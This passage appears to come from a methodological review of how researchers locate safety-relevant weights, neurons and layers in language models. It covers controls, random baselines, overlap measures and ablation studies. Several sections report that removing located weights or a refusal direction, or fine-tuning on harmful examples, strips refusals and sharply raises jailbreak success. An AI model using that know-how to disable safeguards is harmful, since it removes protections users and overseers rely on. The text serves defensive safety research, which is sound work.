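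Each arm therefore needs two refusal rates, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless ones. XSTest, a common test set, contains safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The harmless prompts matter just as much for the matched control. If freezing or removing a random region makes a model refuse indiscriminately, the control's refusal rate rises and the location-specific share falls, even though the control has preserved no useful safety behavior.

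A scorer that works on harmful prompts may not work on harmless ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a judge model that was 98% accurate on 120 answers in its safety evaluation. On harmless prompts, its Cohen's kappa with human raters was only 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The judge counted vague alternatives as compliance. A second judge with stricter criteria reached 0.81.

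Utility also needs its own score, and the study of capability and safety shows how much it can matter. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA and with Safe LoRA on GSM8k, a set of school math problems, and saved several versions of each model.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on math problems | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, most accurate version | 68.5% | 6.9% |
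| Safe LoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The safest version had learned very little math, and reporting only its harmfulness rate would hide the loss of nearly 19 points of accuracy. The most accurate Safe LoRA version lost less than one point on the math task and was almost as safe. On a set of harder science questions, though, the most accurate Safe LoRA version was less accurate than ordinary LoRA (69.9% against 74.1%) and more harmful (6.7% against 3.6%).

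*TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for models that have been fine-tuned or tampered with, measures general ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning exam. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, math and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. One broad exam is therefore a reasonable check for general damage, but it can't replace a test of the task the fine-tuning was supposed to teach.

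### When every arm fails or every arm holds

Even a perfect scorer can't separate arms that all end up at the same extreme. Lee and colleagues had this problem at both ends of the scale. After LoRA training on 100 harmful examples, none of their six models refused more than 7% of harmful prompts, whether they had frozen the located layers, frozen layers elsewhere or frozen nothing. This floor effect shows that the protection failed at that dose, but not whether the located layers were a better choice than others. With refusal rates of 1% for the located region, 6% for the control and 2% without protection, the location-specific share would be a meaningless 5.

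Ceiling effects occur when fine-tuning does too little damage. Training OLMo-2-13B on five or ten harmful examples did not remove its refusals even without protection, so protection had nothing to prevent. Mistral-7B had little safety behavior to lose even before fine-tuning. It refused only 16–18% of harmful prompts, so Lee and colleagues excluded it.

After training on ten harmful examples, Yi-1.5-9B refused 5–13% of harmful prompts without protection, 85–93% with the located layers frozen and 80–87% with other layers frozen. Freezing either set of layers was enough to prevent most of the damage at this dose, so Lee and colleagues go a little too far in calling the comparison uninterpretable because the control also worked. But both arms were so close to the original refusal rate of 93–94% that the experiment could not show whether freezing the located layers would have preserved refusals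 better under further training on harmful examples.

The remedy is to test several doses of fine-tuning and report all of them. At a useful dose, the original model refuses reliably and unprotected fine-tuning removes most of its refusals, which leaves room for the protected arms to differ. Lee and colleagues used this kind of criterion to select runs when searching for the depth at which refusals recover. They dropped 27 of 99 runs, nine because they used Mistral and 18 because the model still refused more than 20% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning. The criterion should depend only on the original model and the unprotected arm, because picking the dose at which the located region beats its control by the widest margin would bias the comparison in that region's favor.

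### How many random regions

Even when the measure can separate the arms, a located region may beat a single random region only because that random region happened to be a bad one. Experimenters can check for this by drawing many random regions of the same size and seeing where the located region ranks among them.

Suppose there is nothing special about the located region. It is then just one more random draw, and with m random regions there are m + 1 results, each equally likely to be the best. The chance that the located region comes first is 1/(m + 1). More generally, if b of the random regions do at least as well as the located one, the p-value is

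p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

The p-value is the probability that the located region would rank at least this well if location made no difference. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least 19 random regions, and with exactly 19 the located region must beat all of them. The smallest possible p-value is 0.17 with five random regions and 0.09 with ten.

Using b/m instead would be wrong, because it gives a p-value of zero when no random region does as well. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains the problem with the example of a geneticist who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, b/m will be zero for about 30 of them, and those p-values will stay zero after any correction for the number of tests.

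Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show how misleading it can be to compare against a single random set. They studied attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention module, in a model that handles images and text. They forced chosen sets of heads to attend to one part of an image and measured how far this moved the model's answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. They compared each chosen set with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, and none of the 12 chosen sets did significantly better than its own random sets. Two earlier papers on such heads had each used only one random set, which could have made almost any chosen set look good or bad.

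On another measure, the random sets hardly varied. When Kadir and Sonntag stopped heads from attending to the image, random sets scored close to zero, while the best two of the chosen sets scored about 0.12, 17–19 standard deviations above the random ones. A single random set would have led to the right conclusion here, but they had to draw more to know that.

They used 20 random sets for most comparisons, and 250 for those two. They needed the larger number because they were testing 12 sets at once. Their correction for multiple tests multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, so the p-value for a result that beats all 20 random sets rises from 0.048 to 0.57. For a result that beats all 250, it rises from 0.004 to 0.048.

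Beating 19 random regions is still a fairly weak result, because it only rules out that the located region is an ordinary one. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) describes a test for stronger claims. The test counts how often a candidate circuit beats random circuits and compares that with the count expected if it beat a stated percentage of them. By the same reasoning, showing at the 5% level that a located region is better than 90% of random regions requires comparing it with at least 29 of them and beating every one, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047.

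Current practice often falls short of these numbers. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) uses five random sets of neurons in its main results and ten in a closer check. Lee and colleagues freeze only one displaced band of layers per model as their control, so the smallest possible p-value for a single model is 0.5. The number of possible bands is also limited. A block of 18 neighboring layers in a 32-layer model can start at only 15 places, so even if the located block beat all 14 alternatives, p would be 1/15, or about 0.067. Many of those alternatives would also share most of their layers with the located block. Scattered layers allow far more draws, but they don't match the shape of the located region.

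An experiment with few draws can still be useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that this kind of test is valid for any number of draws, and that the number only limits how small the p-value can get. Agreement across models can also add some of the missing evidence, although related models don't count as separate cases. Lee and colleagues tested six models from four families, and note that even if the result goes in the same direction in all four families, the one-sided p-value can't be below 0.0625.

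### Seeds and regions vary separately

Papers often report three or five training seeds for each arm, but a control run with several seeds is still one control. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, a new seed usually changes the training examples, the test prompts, the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the data, but it does not change which layers the control freezes. More seeds therefore give a better estimate of the effect of freezing those layers, but no information about freezing others.

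If results vary between random regions with standard deviation σ_R and between seeds with standard deviation σ_S, the variance of the control's average over m regions with s seeds each is

σ_R²/m + σ_S²/(m·s).

In a made-up example, the standard deviation is 0.10 across regions and 0.05 across seeds within a region. One region with three seeds then gives a standard error of 0.104, and running 100 seeds on that region lowers it only to 0.100. Nineteen regions with one seed each give a standard error of 0.026, using about a fifth of the compute needed for the 100 seeds.

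Seeds still matter because the located arm has only one region, and its score depends partly on chance in training. Besides the differences between seeds, Fraser and colleagues found that scores varied when they tested one model five times with some randomness in its word choice, and that fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts.

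Large differences can be detected despite this noise. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless requests with alarming keywords added. The attack success rate was 0.69 when they scattered four keywords through each request and 0.05 when they put the same keywords at the end. They ran only one seed per condition, so they rely only on contrasts of about this size. Detecting a gap of 0.05 between a located region and its control would take many more runs. Three seeds are too few, because even with no real difference, the located arm would win all three times with probability 1/2³, or 0.125. *When Certificates Fail* (2026), a study of models that process brain signals, gives the same figure as the minimum for three runs.

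The ranking test also requires treating all regions equally. If an experimenter averages three seeds for the located region but runs each random region only once, the random results will vary more for that reason alone, which may hide a real advantage of the located region. Using three seeds for the located region and each of 19 random ones takes 60 fine-tuning runs per model and dose. That is realistic for LoRA on 100 examples, but full fine-tuning on a large data set would require a lot of compute. Researchers who can't do that many runs can still publish the score of every random region they tried, so that readers can see how widely the controls vary.

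## Checking whether different data locate the same region

Checking whether a located region is stable usually takes no fine-tuning, whereas comparing a protection with its controls can take dozens of fine-tuning runs. The experimenter runs the same locating method on several sets of harmful prompts and sees whether it picks the same parameters each time. With SNIP, ten sets of 128 prompts require 1,280 backward passes through the network, and a single training pass over Alpaca requires about 40 times as many.

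It makes sense to run this test first, because if the region changes with the prompts, the experimenter has several candidates to freeze and no obvious reason to prefer one.

### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), called the Jaccard index when there are only two regions. It is the number of parameters in every region divided by the number in at least one. IoU is 1 when the regions are identical and 0 when no parameter is in every region.

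The regions being compared should be about the same size. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of weights whose removal had similar effects on refusals, although their overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU), was only 0.02%. But one set was about 2,600 times as large as the other, so their IoU would have been only 0.04% even if the larger set had contained all of the smaller one. The low figure therefore doesn't show that the two sets are unrelated.

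Some overlap occurs by chance. Suppose two regions each hold a random fraction q of the parameters. Any given parameter is in both regions with probability q² and in at least one of them with probability 2q − q². The IoU to expect is therefore about

q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q).

Two random regions have an expected intersection over union (IoU) of 0.005 if each holds 1% of the parameters, and 0.11 if each holds 20%. Two random halves of a model's layers would have an IoU of about 0.33. With ten random regions that each hold a fraction q of the parameters, a parameter is in all of them with probability q¹⁰, so even regions of 20% have an expected IoU of about 0.0000001.

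For small regions, almost any visible overlap exceeds what chance would produce. For larger ones, the experimenter has to compare the overlap with chance explicitly. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) does this for circuits located with different but defensible analysis choices. Its instability score, where lower means more stable, was 0.27 for the located circuits and 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The study covers only one model and one task.

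An IoU above chance is still weak evidence that a method has located weights involved in refusals. A method that ignored the prompts and listed the largest weights would get an IoU of 1. Wanda does this in part, because a weight's size is a factor in its score. A better baseline than chance is the overlap with a region that the same method locates on harmless data.

Orgad and colleagues used this baseline to study a different behavior, writing harmful answers. They located weights separately for several kinds of harmful content and found that these sets of weights overlapped substantially with each other, but had close to zero overlap with weights located using trivia questions. A list of the largest weights would have failed this check because it would have overlapped just as much with the trivia list.

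### How the number of regions changes the result

With more than two regions, an experimenter can either average the IoU over all pairs or calculate a single IoU for all the regions at once. The two results can be very different.

Suppose each region holds 100 weights, of which 80 are the same every time. The other 20 are random picks from a very large network, so they almost never coincide. Two of these regions share 80 weights and together cover 120, which gives an IoU of 0.67. Ten of them share the same 80 weights but cover 80 + 10 × 20 = 280, which gives an IoU of 0.29. In general, if a fraction c of each region belongs to the shared core, the IoU of n regions is

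c / (c + n(1 − c)).

| Share of each region in the common core | IoU of two regions | IoU of ten regions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Real regions don't divide so neatly into a core and random extras. A weight near the cutoff may make it with some sets of prompts and miss it with others, so it might appear in six or seven regions out of ten. But the formula still gives an upper limit on the size of the core. If ten regions of equal size have an IoU of 0.29, at most about 80% of each region can belong to all ten.

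The common part can also be much smaller than that. If nine regions consist of the same 100 weights and a tenth region of 100 weights shares only 45 of them, all ten have 45 weights in common and together cover 155, so the IoU is again 0.29. The average over pairs is 0.86, compared with 0.67 in the first example. Experimenters should publish the pairwise values along with the ten-way figure, since a single outlier and a general lack of agreement require different responses.

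### Four methods and ten sets of prompts

Li and colleagues ran this test on four published approaches: SNIP and Wanda (which they treat as one approach), SafeNeuron, NLSR and SafeLayer. For all except SafeLayer, they located ten regions per model. They located one using the harmful prompts from the method's original paper, and the other nine using samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers labeled by type and severity of harm. Each set had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR.

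They also used ordinary Alpaca instructions to locate a utility region, removed that region from all ten safety regions, and measured the overlap again. The ranges below cover several models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cutoffs.

| Method | What it selects | Ten-way IoU | Ten-way IoU without the utility region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
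| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Entries of LoRA matrices | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues call most of this overlap low to moderate and conclude that the methods don't reliably find a region that is independent of the data. Their ideal is an IoU of exactly 1, which is strict for any method with a cutoff. By the formula above, the regions SNIP finds could share a common core of up to 80–90% of each region, and those Wanda finds could share up to 92–96%. These are upper limits, but they allow for much more agreement than is apparent from the raw figures.

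The overlap of 0.01 comes from NLSR on Mistral-7B and allows a common core of at most 9%. It is hard to interpret, because NLSR trains a new LoRA adapter on each dataset, and different matrices A and B can produce the same weight change. For example, swapping two columns of B and the matching two rows of A moves entries within each matrix but leaves the product BA unchanged. Two adapters could therefore produce the same weight change and still have little overlap. NLSR reached 0.39 on Llama-3-8B and 0.45 on Qwen2.5-7B, so this doesn't lower the overlap equally in every model.

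The drop in IoU after removing the utility region is stronger evidence against a distinct safety region. With Wanda on Llama-2-7B-Chat and both the safety and utility cutoffs at 1%, the IoU fell from 0.57 to 0.31. If the ten safety regions together covered 100 weights and all ten shared 57 of them, lowering the IoU to 0.31 by removing only shared weights would mean removing about 38, since 19/62 is about 0.31. If some of the removed weights were not shared, even more shared ones would have to be removed. So at least about two-thirds of the weights that Wanda found with every set of harmful prompts were also among its top weights for ordinary instructions.

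The same calculation gives at least 39% for SNIP on that model and nearly 90% for SafeNeuron. The part of the region that was found repeatedly was therefore largely general-purpose, at least for Wanda and SafeNeuron. Refusals may still depend on that part, but a high IoU alone is poor evidence that a region is specific to safety.

### Layers with an uncertain boundary

Of SafeLayer's two stages, only the first, which compares activations on harmful and harmless prompts, gave consistent results. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with all ten sets of harmful prompts, so the rough depth at which models start to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts seems stable.

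The second stage was less reliable. It finds the upper boundary by scaling a growing block of layers and counting wrongful refusals, such as refusing to answer a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so Li and colleagues tried a keyword search and a GPT-4 judge. The judge agreed closely with a human rater (Cohen's kappa 0.88–0.98, depending on the model), but neither method reproduced the published results.

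When the search was repeated with two other sets of harmless requests, refusals on Llama-3-8B-Instruct peaked at different upper boundaries, including layers 13, 16 and 28. If the region starts at layer 6, a developer who wants to freeze the safety layers would freeze eight layers if it ended at layer 13 and 23 layers if it ended at layer 28.

### The order of the datasets and the topics of the prompts

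Adding another region can never raise the overall IoU, so Li and colleagues also checked whether it levels off. Using SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the utility region removed, they started with the original prompts and added the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples one by one. The last sample lowered the IoU by only 3.3%, which looks like convergence. When they reversed the order, adding the original prompts last lowered the IoU by 23.7%.

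This fall is larger than random variation at the edges of the regions would easily produce. In the shared-core model, the tenth region can't lower the IoU by more than 10%. The original prompts also look like an outlier in the pairwise results, because the IoU between their region and each of the others was at least 0.10 lower than the IoU between any two of the others.

The nine samples came from one collection and had almost the same average content, which explains why their results were similar. For SafeNeuron, SNIP and Wanda, the ten-way figures therefore compare two sources of prompts, one of them sampled nine times. These figures are good evidence that changing the source changes the region, but they don't show how ten unrelated sources would compare.

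Li and colleagues tested the effect of topic directly by making sets of prompts that each covered a single type of harm, such as cybercrime, drugs or human trafficking. Across pairs of sets, the correlation between text similarity and the IoU of the two regions was 0.51–0.77 for SNIP and Wanda, but only 0.12–0.28 for SafeNeuron. Regions located with SNIP or Wanda therefore seem to depend partly on the topic of the harmful requests.

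The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the correlations. The correlations for SNIP and Wanda use only five topics, which make ten pairs, and each topic appears in four of them. Ordinary p-values treat the pairs as independent, so they tend to overstate the evidence. Even by that measure, the correlations for SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat were not significant (p = 0.10–0.13). SafeNeuron's correlations were weaker but came from more data, with twelve topics and 66 pairs.

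### Higher overlap with another method

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety neurons it identifies are largely the same from one run to the next. The method records MLP activations for harmful and harmless prompts and trains a simple classifier in each layer to tell the two apart. It selects neurons with a positive classifier weight more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. It then trains only these neurons, so that the model refuses harmful requests, and freezes the rest of the model.

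The stability tests covered ten models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma families. Changing only the classifier's random seed gave an average pairwise IoU of 0.77 (range 0.63–0.91 across models). Switching between two sets of harmful prompts while keeping the harmless prompts the same gave an average of 0.90 (range 0.84–0.95).

Much of the apparent conflict with Li and colleagues comes from comparing two regions instead of ten. If the extra neurons in each region were random, a pairwise IoU of 0.90 would correspond to a ten-way IoU of about 0.65, and 0.77 would correspond to 0.40. Both ten-way values are within the range that SNIP, Wanda and SafeNeuron reached before the utility region was removed.

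Qwen2.5-7B is the only model on which both groups tested neurons, and each found its lowest overlap there. Behrouzi and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.84 across datasets, which converts to a ten-way IoU of about 0.51. SafeNeuron reported a ten-way IoU of 0.48. These results don't contradict each other, but the close match may be a coincidence because the two methods choose neurons in different ways.

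The number of regions doesn't fully explain the gap, though. The classifier in *NeST* already contrasts harmful with harmless prompts, so SafeNeuron's results without the utility region may be the fairer comparison. Those ten-way figures of 0.14–0.19 convert to a pairwise IoU of about 0.45–0.54, well below 0.90.

One likely reason for the remaining gap is that Behrouzi and colleagues changed less of the data. They replaced only the harmful prompts, but the classifier also depends on the harmless ones. Those were difficult reasoning questions, so the classifier could tell the two kinds apart partly by style. Neurons that respond to the style of a reasoning question would then look stable whichever harmful prompts were used. Repeating the test with different harmless prompts, including some that sound dangerous, would show how much this matters.

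On nine of the ten models, changing the random seed altered the region more than changing the harmful prompts did, which is a little surprising. Behrouzi and colleagues plausibly attribute this mainly to redundant neurons and neurons close to the cutoff. The result also means that changing the seed and the prompts together might give a lower overlap than changing either alone.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, found even higher stability with a third method. They compared a model's activations before and after safety training and selected the 20,000 neurons that differed most. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the selected neurons overlapped by more than 95%. But these neurons also correlated strongly with those located the same way for helpfulness training, so much of the region was not specific to safety.

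### What a low ten-way IoU means

A low ten-way IoU shows that the exact boundary of the region depends on the data, and it limits how large the common core can be. If Li and colleagues had found an IoU of 0.29 with unrelated sources of prompts, and a developer had frozen the region from only one source, at least 20% of the frozen weights would have been missing from one or more of the other regions.

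When different data locate different regions, the locating method may be noisy, so the disagreement doesn't show that the model has no safety region. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares two methods of locating circuits on four samples of 1,000 examples each. The newer method gave more consistent circuits than the older one, and both methods' circuits reproduced the model's behavior about equally well. Both methods were tested on the same models, so the older method must have caused some of the disagreement between its circuits.

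Small samples can also reduce overlap. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, the average pairwise IoU rose steadily as the number of images used to locate each circuit increased from 8 to 128. The 128 prompts that Wei and colleagues used for SNIP and Wanda may be too few to produce a stable list of individual weights. However, more data doesn't guarantee high overlap, since NLSR used 2,000 examples per set and still had the lowest overlap.

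An experimenter can resample the data to separate noise from a real dependence on the prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) recommend a bootstrap, which draws new datasets of the same size from the original, with replacement, and repeats the whole localization on each. They used 100 such datasets in their tests on simple language tasks and found that the located circuits often varied greatly.

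A useful test compares how much the safety region varies across resamples of one prompt set with how much it varies across prompt sets from different sources. If the variation is similar, noise is probably the main problem, and more prompts may help. If the region varies across sources but stays stable across resamples, it depends on the content of the prompts. The SafeNeuron results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct look more like the second case, because the regions from the nine similar samples were more similar to each other than to the region from the original prompts.

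A low IoU doesn't show that a protection will fail. Li and colleagues present their results as a diagnosis of consistency and don't dispute that the methods have worked in particular settings. The parameters that the regions share may be enough to preserve refusals. The network may also contain several groups of parameters that can do the same job, so different prompts could identify different groups that are all worth protecting. Even if every dataset located the same region before fine-tuning, refusals might no longer depend on that region afterward.

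When different prompts give different regions, the experimenter can freeze either the weights that all the regions share or every weight that appears in at least one of them. In the example with ten regions of 100 weights, that means freezing either 80 weights or 280. Freezing the larger set would cover more of the possible safety weights but restrict fine-tuning more, so each option needs its own matched control.

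## Removing the located parameters to test whether safety depends on them

Different prompts can lead to the same region even if the model doesn't use that region to refuse. Experimenters can check whether it does by ablation, which means removing the region and running the same test prompts again.

If the region produces refusals and does little else, removing it should make the model refuse far fewer harmful prompts but do ordinary tasks about as well as before. Removing the same number of parameters at random should leave both refusals and task performance about the same. Without this comparison, the drop in refusals might result from losing that many parameters anywhere in the model.

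Removing parameters often garbles a model's text, which can mislead safety scorers in opposite directions. A phrase search finds no refusals in gibberish, so the model appears to have lost its safety, while a classifier that searches for harmful content usually finds none, so the same model appears safe. In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) had another model check whether each answer was valid text. They removed the 10% of neurons with the highest safety scores from a small Llama model they had trained to withstand such removals. The classifier counted only 16 of 313 answers as harmful, which looks like robust safety, but none of the answers was valid.

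### The founding experiments on Llama-2

Wei and colleagues ran the original experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat, two Meta models with extensive safety training. They used SNIP to locate safety weights, excluded those that also ranked high on ordinary instructions, and set the rest of the located weights to zero. They tested safety on 100 harmful prompts that they had not used to locate the weights. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. They measured utility as average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of reading, reasoning and science.

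The table gives their results for the smaller model. The ranges cover the best settings from a wide search.

| Removed from Llama-2-7B-chat | ASR on plain harmful prompts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.58 |
| Under 1% of weights, utility weights excluded | 6–21% | 0.54–0.58 |
| 2–3% of weights, utility weights excluded | 70–92% | 0.51–0.53 |
| Under 100 of 4,096 directions per matrix, utility directions excluded | 65–71% | 0.57–0.59 |
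| Top-scored safety weights, nothing excluded | Near 100% | About 0.35 |

At the best settings, removing 2–3% of the weights nearly eliminated refusal. The larger model gave similar results, with an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 98%. Reporting only the best settings makes the method look somewhat better than it is, but luck in the search for settings is very unlikely to explain a rise in ASR from 0% to 92%.

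Wei and colleagues call the loss of utility mild, which slightly understates it. Three of the six tests offer two possible answers and the other three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375 on average. The model lost between a quarter and a third of its accuracy above that level.

The last row is weak evidence because, by the same baseline, an accuracy of 0.35 is no better than guessing. A model in that state probably can't write a coherent refusal, and the phrase search counts whatever it writes instead as a successful attack. This result supports Wei and colleagues' reason for excluding the utility weights.

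The best evidence that the located parameters are specific to safety comes from removing directions instead of single weights. For each weight matrix, researchers found the output directions that mattered most for refusals and removed only the part that ordinary instructions didn't use. Accuracy stayed at its original level, while the attack success rate rose to around 70%. The model still refused about a third of the harmful prompts, so this region was not the only source of refusals.

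After smaller removals, of under 1% of its weights, the larger model still refused most plain harmful prompts. But when the prompts ended in an adversarial suffix, a string of text that attackers optimize to make a model comply, the attack success rate (ASR) was 82–92%. The intact model had resisted all of the same suffixes. An ablation study that uses only plain prompts can therefore miss much of what a region contributes to safety.

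### Which experiments removed random parameters too

Wei and colleagues don't report a comparison with random removal for any of these removals. They report one only in a different experiment, where they removed the weights with the lowest safety scores. Removing 10% of the weights at random reduced accuracy to below 0.5 and made the model noticeably less safe. Removing the lowest-scored weights instead left accuracy fairly stable and slightly improved the smaller model's resistance to some attacks.

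They take this as support for their safety scores, but almost any sensible importance score would have passed the same test. SNIP and Wanda both multiply by the size of the weight, so a weight with a low score often has little effect on any behavior. The result also can't replace the missing control, because removing 10% of the weights may do much more damage than removing 3%.

Later experiments added a comparison with randomly chosen neurons. *GateBreaker* (2025) tested eight mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many modules. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 64.9% after removing the located neurons, compared with 7.8% after removing the same number of random neurons from anywhere in the model and 11.8% after removing that many random neurons from modules already linked to safety. The number of neurons removed therefore doesn't by itself explain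 the loss of refusals in these models.

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025), a study of how reasoning can make models less safe, reports how switching off neurons affects both safety and math. Switching off the located neurons raised the rate of misaligned answers by 13.26% on average, while switching off equally many random neurons lowered it by 2.19%. Math accuracy fell by 18.19% with the located neurons off and by 7.32% with the random ones off. The located neurons matter for safety, but they matter at least as much for math, so they fail the specificity test.

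The math scores also show a weakness in the usual control, because removing the same number of random neurons doesn't necessarily do the same amount of damage. A locating method tends to select parameters that are active or large, while most randomly chosen parameters do very little. Removing the random set therefore does less damage, and the model might keep refusing for that reason alone.

A stricter control would remove random parameters until utility fell as far as it did when the located parameters were removed, and then compare refusals. Experimenters could also choose random parameters with sizes or utility scores similar to those of the located ones. In *When Thinking Backfires*, the stricter control would switch off enough random neurons to lower math accuracy by about 18%. If the model still gave no more misaligned answers than before, general damage would no longer plausibly explain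 the effect of removing the located neurons.

### Training a model to survive the removal

If a model's refusals depend on a few neurons, developers can try to remove that dependence through training. Several groups did this in 2026 by switching off the located neurons while training the model to refuse, so that it had to learn to refuse using the rest of the network.

Ying and colleagues trained ten models this way, with about 600 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The neurons were off only while the model was being trained to refuse. On harmless prompts, all neurons were on and the model was trained to match its original answers. They then ran a locating method again on each trained model and removed the neurons it found. This is a much better test than removing the original neurons, because the training might have moved refusals to another small set. After the removal, the original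 models gave harmful answers to 80–279 of 313 prompts, and the trained models to 1–44.

They also repeated the training on three models, both with no neurons switched off and with an equally large random set switched off. The table gives the number of harmful answers, out of 313, after they repeated the localization and removed the neurons it found.

| Model | Nothing off in training | Random neurons off | Located neurons off |
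|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 220 | 209 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 120 | 103 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 225 | 217 | 4 |

If we treat the version with nothing switched off as the unprotected arm, the location-specific shares are 95%, 85% and 96%. Switching off random neurons barely helped, so the choice of neurons mattered for this kind of training.

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually switched off the located neurons during training, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and restored them all at the end. They then measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 after a new round of localization and removal. On Gemma-2-2B, harmfulness was 0.71 for the original model, 0.52 after the same training with no neurons switched off, 0.50 with random neurons switched off, and 0.23 with the located neurons switched off.

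Here too, the location-specific share is high (93%) compared with training that switched nothing off. But the random arm also produced a drop of 0.21, which is 44% of the total drop from 0.71 to 0.23, mainly because extra safety training helps whichever neurons are off. Comparing the finished model only with the original would have attributed that 0.21 to the location.

A trained model could also pass the removal test because its new safety neurons are harder to find. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko checked for this by removing three times as many neurons. The harmfulness scores of four trained models rose to between 0.25 and 0.39, still far below the original models' scores of 0.71–0.81 after the smaller removal. They also tried removing the refusal direction from the models' activations instead of removing neurons. The original models then scored 0.57–0.80, and the trained ones scored 0.05–0.30.

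Both checks make hidden neurons a less likely explanation, but they don't rule it out. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they can't directly measure how widely safety is spread, because the locating methods are imperfect. But they can show that the model depends less on the neurons these methods find.

The located neurons can also change during training. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of safety training with ordinary fine-tuning and located the neurons again every 200 steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR after removal was 0.89 without their method, 0.04 with it, and 0.29 when they used a list of neurons fixed at the start. They attribute the gap between 0.04 and 0.29 to the fixed list going out of date. That may well be right, but the fixed list also came from a different locating method, which could explain some of the gap. Ying and colleagues used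 a fixed list throughout and still got good results.

All of this training can have side effects. When Ying and colleagues left out the part of the training that preserved answers to harmless prompts, refusal phrases appeared in 27–73 of 100 answers to school math problems. Even with that part included, Gemma-7B's math accuracy fell from 33% to 26%. A model that refuses too readily would do very well on a removal test, so the test needs to include harmless prompts, just as testing after fine-tuning does.

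### When the model has a backup

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that removing a single direction from a model's activations sharply raised the attack success rate (ASR) in all four models they tested, even though earlier research had linked refusals to several separate directions. A model with many features linked to refusals can therefore still depend on one of them to refuse.

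To give the model backups, each round of their training method finds a direction that the current model needs in order to refuse, removes it along with those from all earlier rounds, and trains the model to refuse without them. The finished models had several directions that could each cause refusals. Against six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, the average ASR was 90.3–97.3% lower than in the original models.

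A negative ablation result is hard to interpret because another region may act as a backup for the one removed. Suppose two regions can each produce refusals without the other. An experimenter who removes them one at a time will see no change and conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would end the refusals. If refusals survive an ablation, the model doesn't need that region, but it may still be using it. Testing regions in combination can reveal backups, but the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to try them all.

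### Detecting harmful prompts and refusing them

Many locating methods skip ablation and search for parts of the model that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about harmfulness, but not that the model uses this information to refuse.

Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat. About half of the probes distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy, and the least accurate reached 78%. They then removed the heads with the most accurate probes, between 10 and 300 at a time. At every level of remaining utility, this raised the attack success rate less than removing the weights they had located with SNIP and the utility exclusion.

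Hundreds of heads scored above 95%, so probe accuracy can't identify the few that might matter. The prompts also made the task too easy. The harmful instructions came from AdvBench, a collection of blunt harmful requests, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca. Lee and colleagues found that a classifier using only word frequencies could separate these two collections almost perfectly, scoring 0.992 out of 1. Many of the heads may therefore have been responding to vocabulary.

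For their own probes, Lee and colleagues took both harmful and harmless prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, where the wording of the two is more alike. As a control that other researchers could easily copy, they trained the same probes on three base models that had never had safety training and on the aligned versions of those models. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

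| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 0.834–0.846 |
| Activations of base models | 0.907–0.944 |
| Activations of aligned models | 0.946–0.976 |

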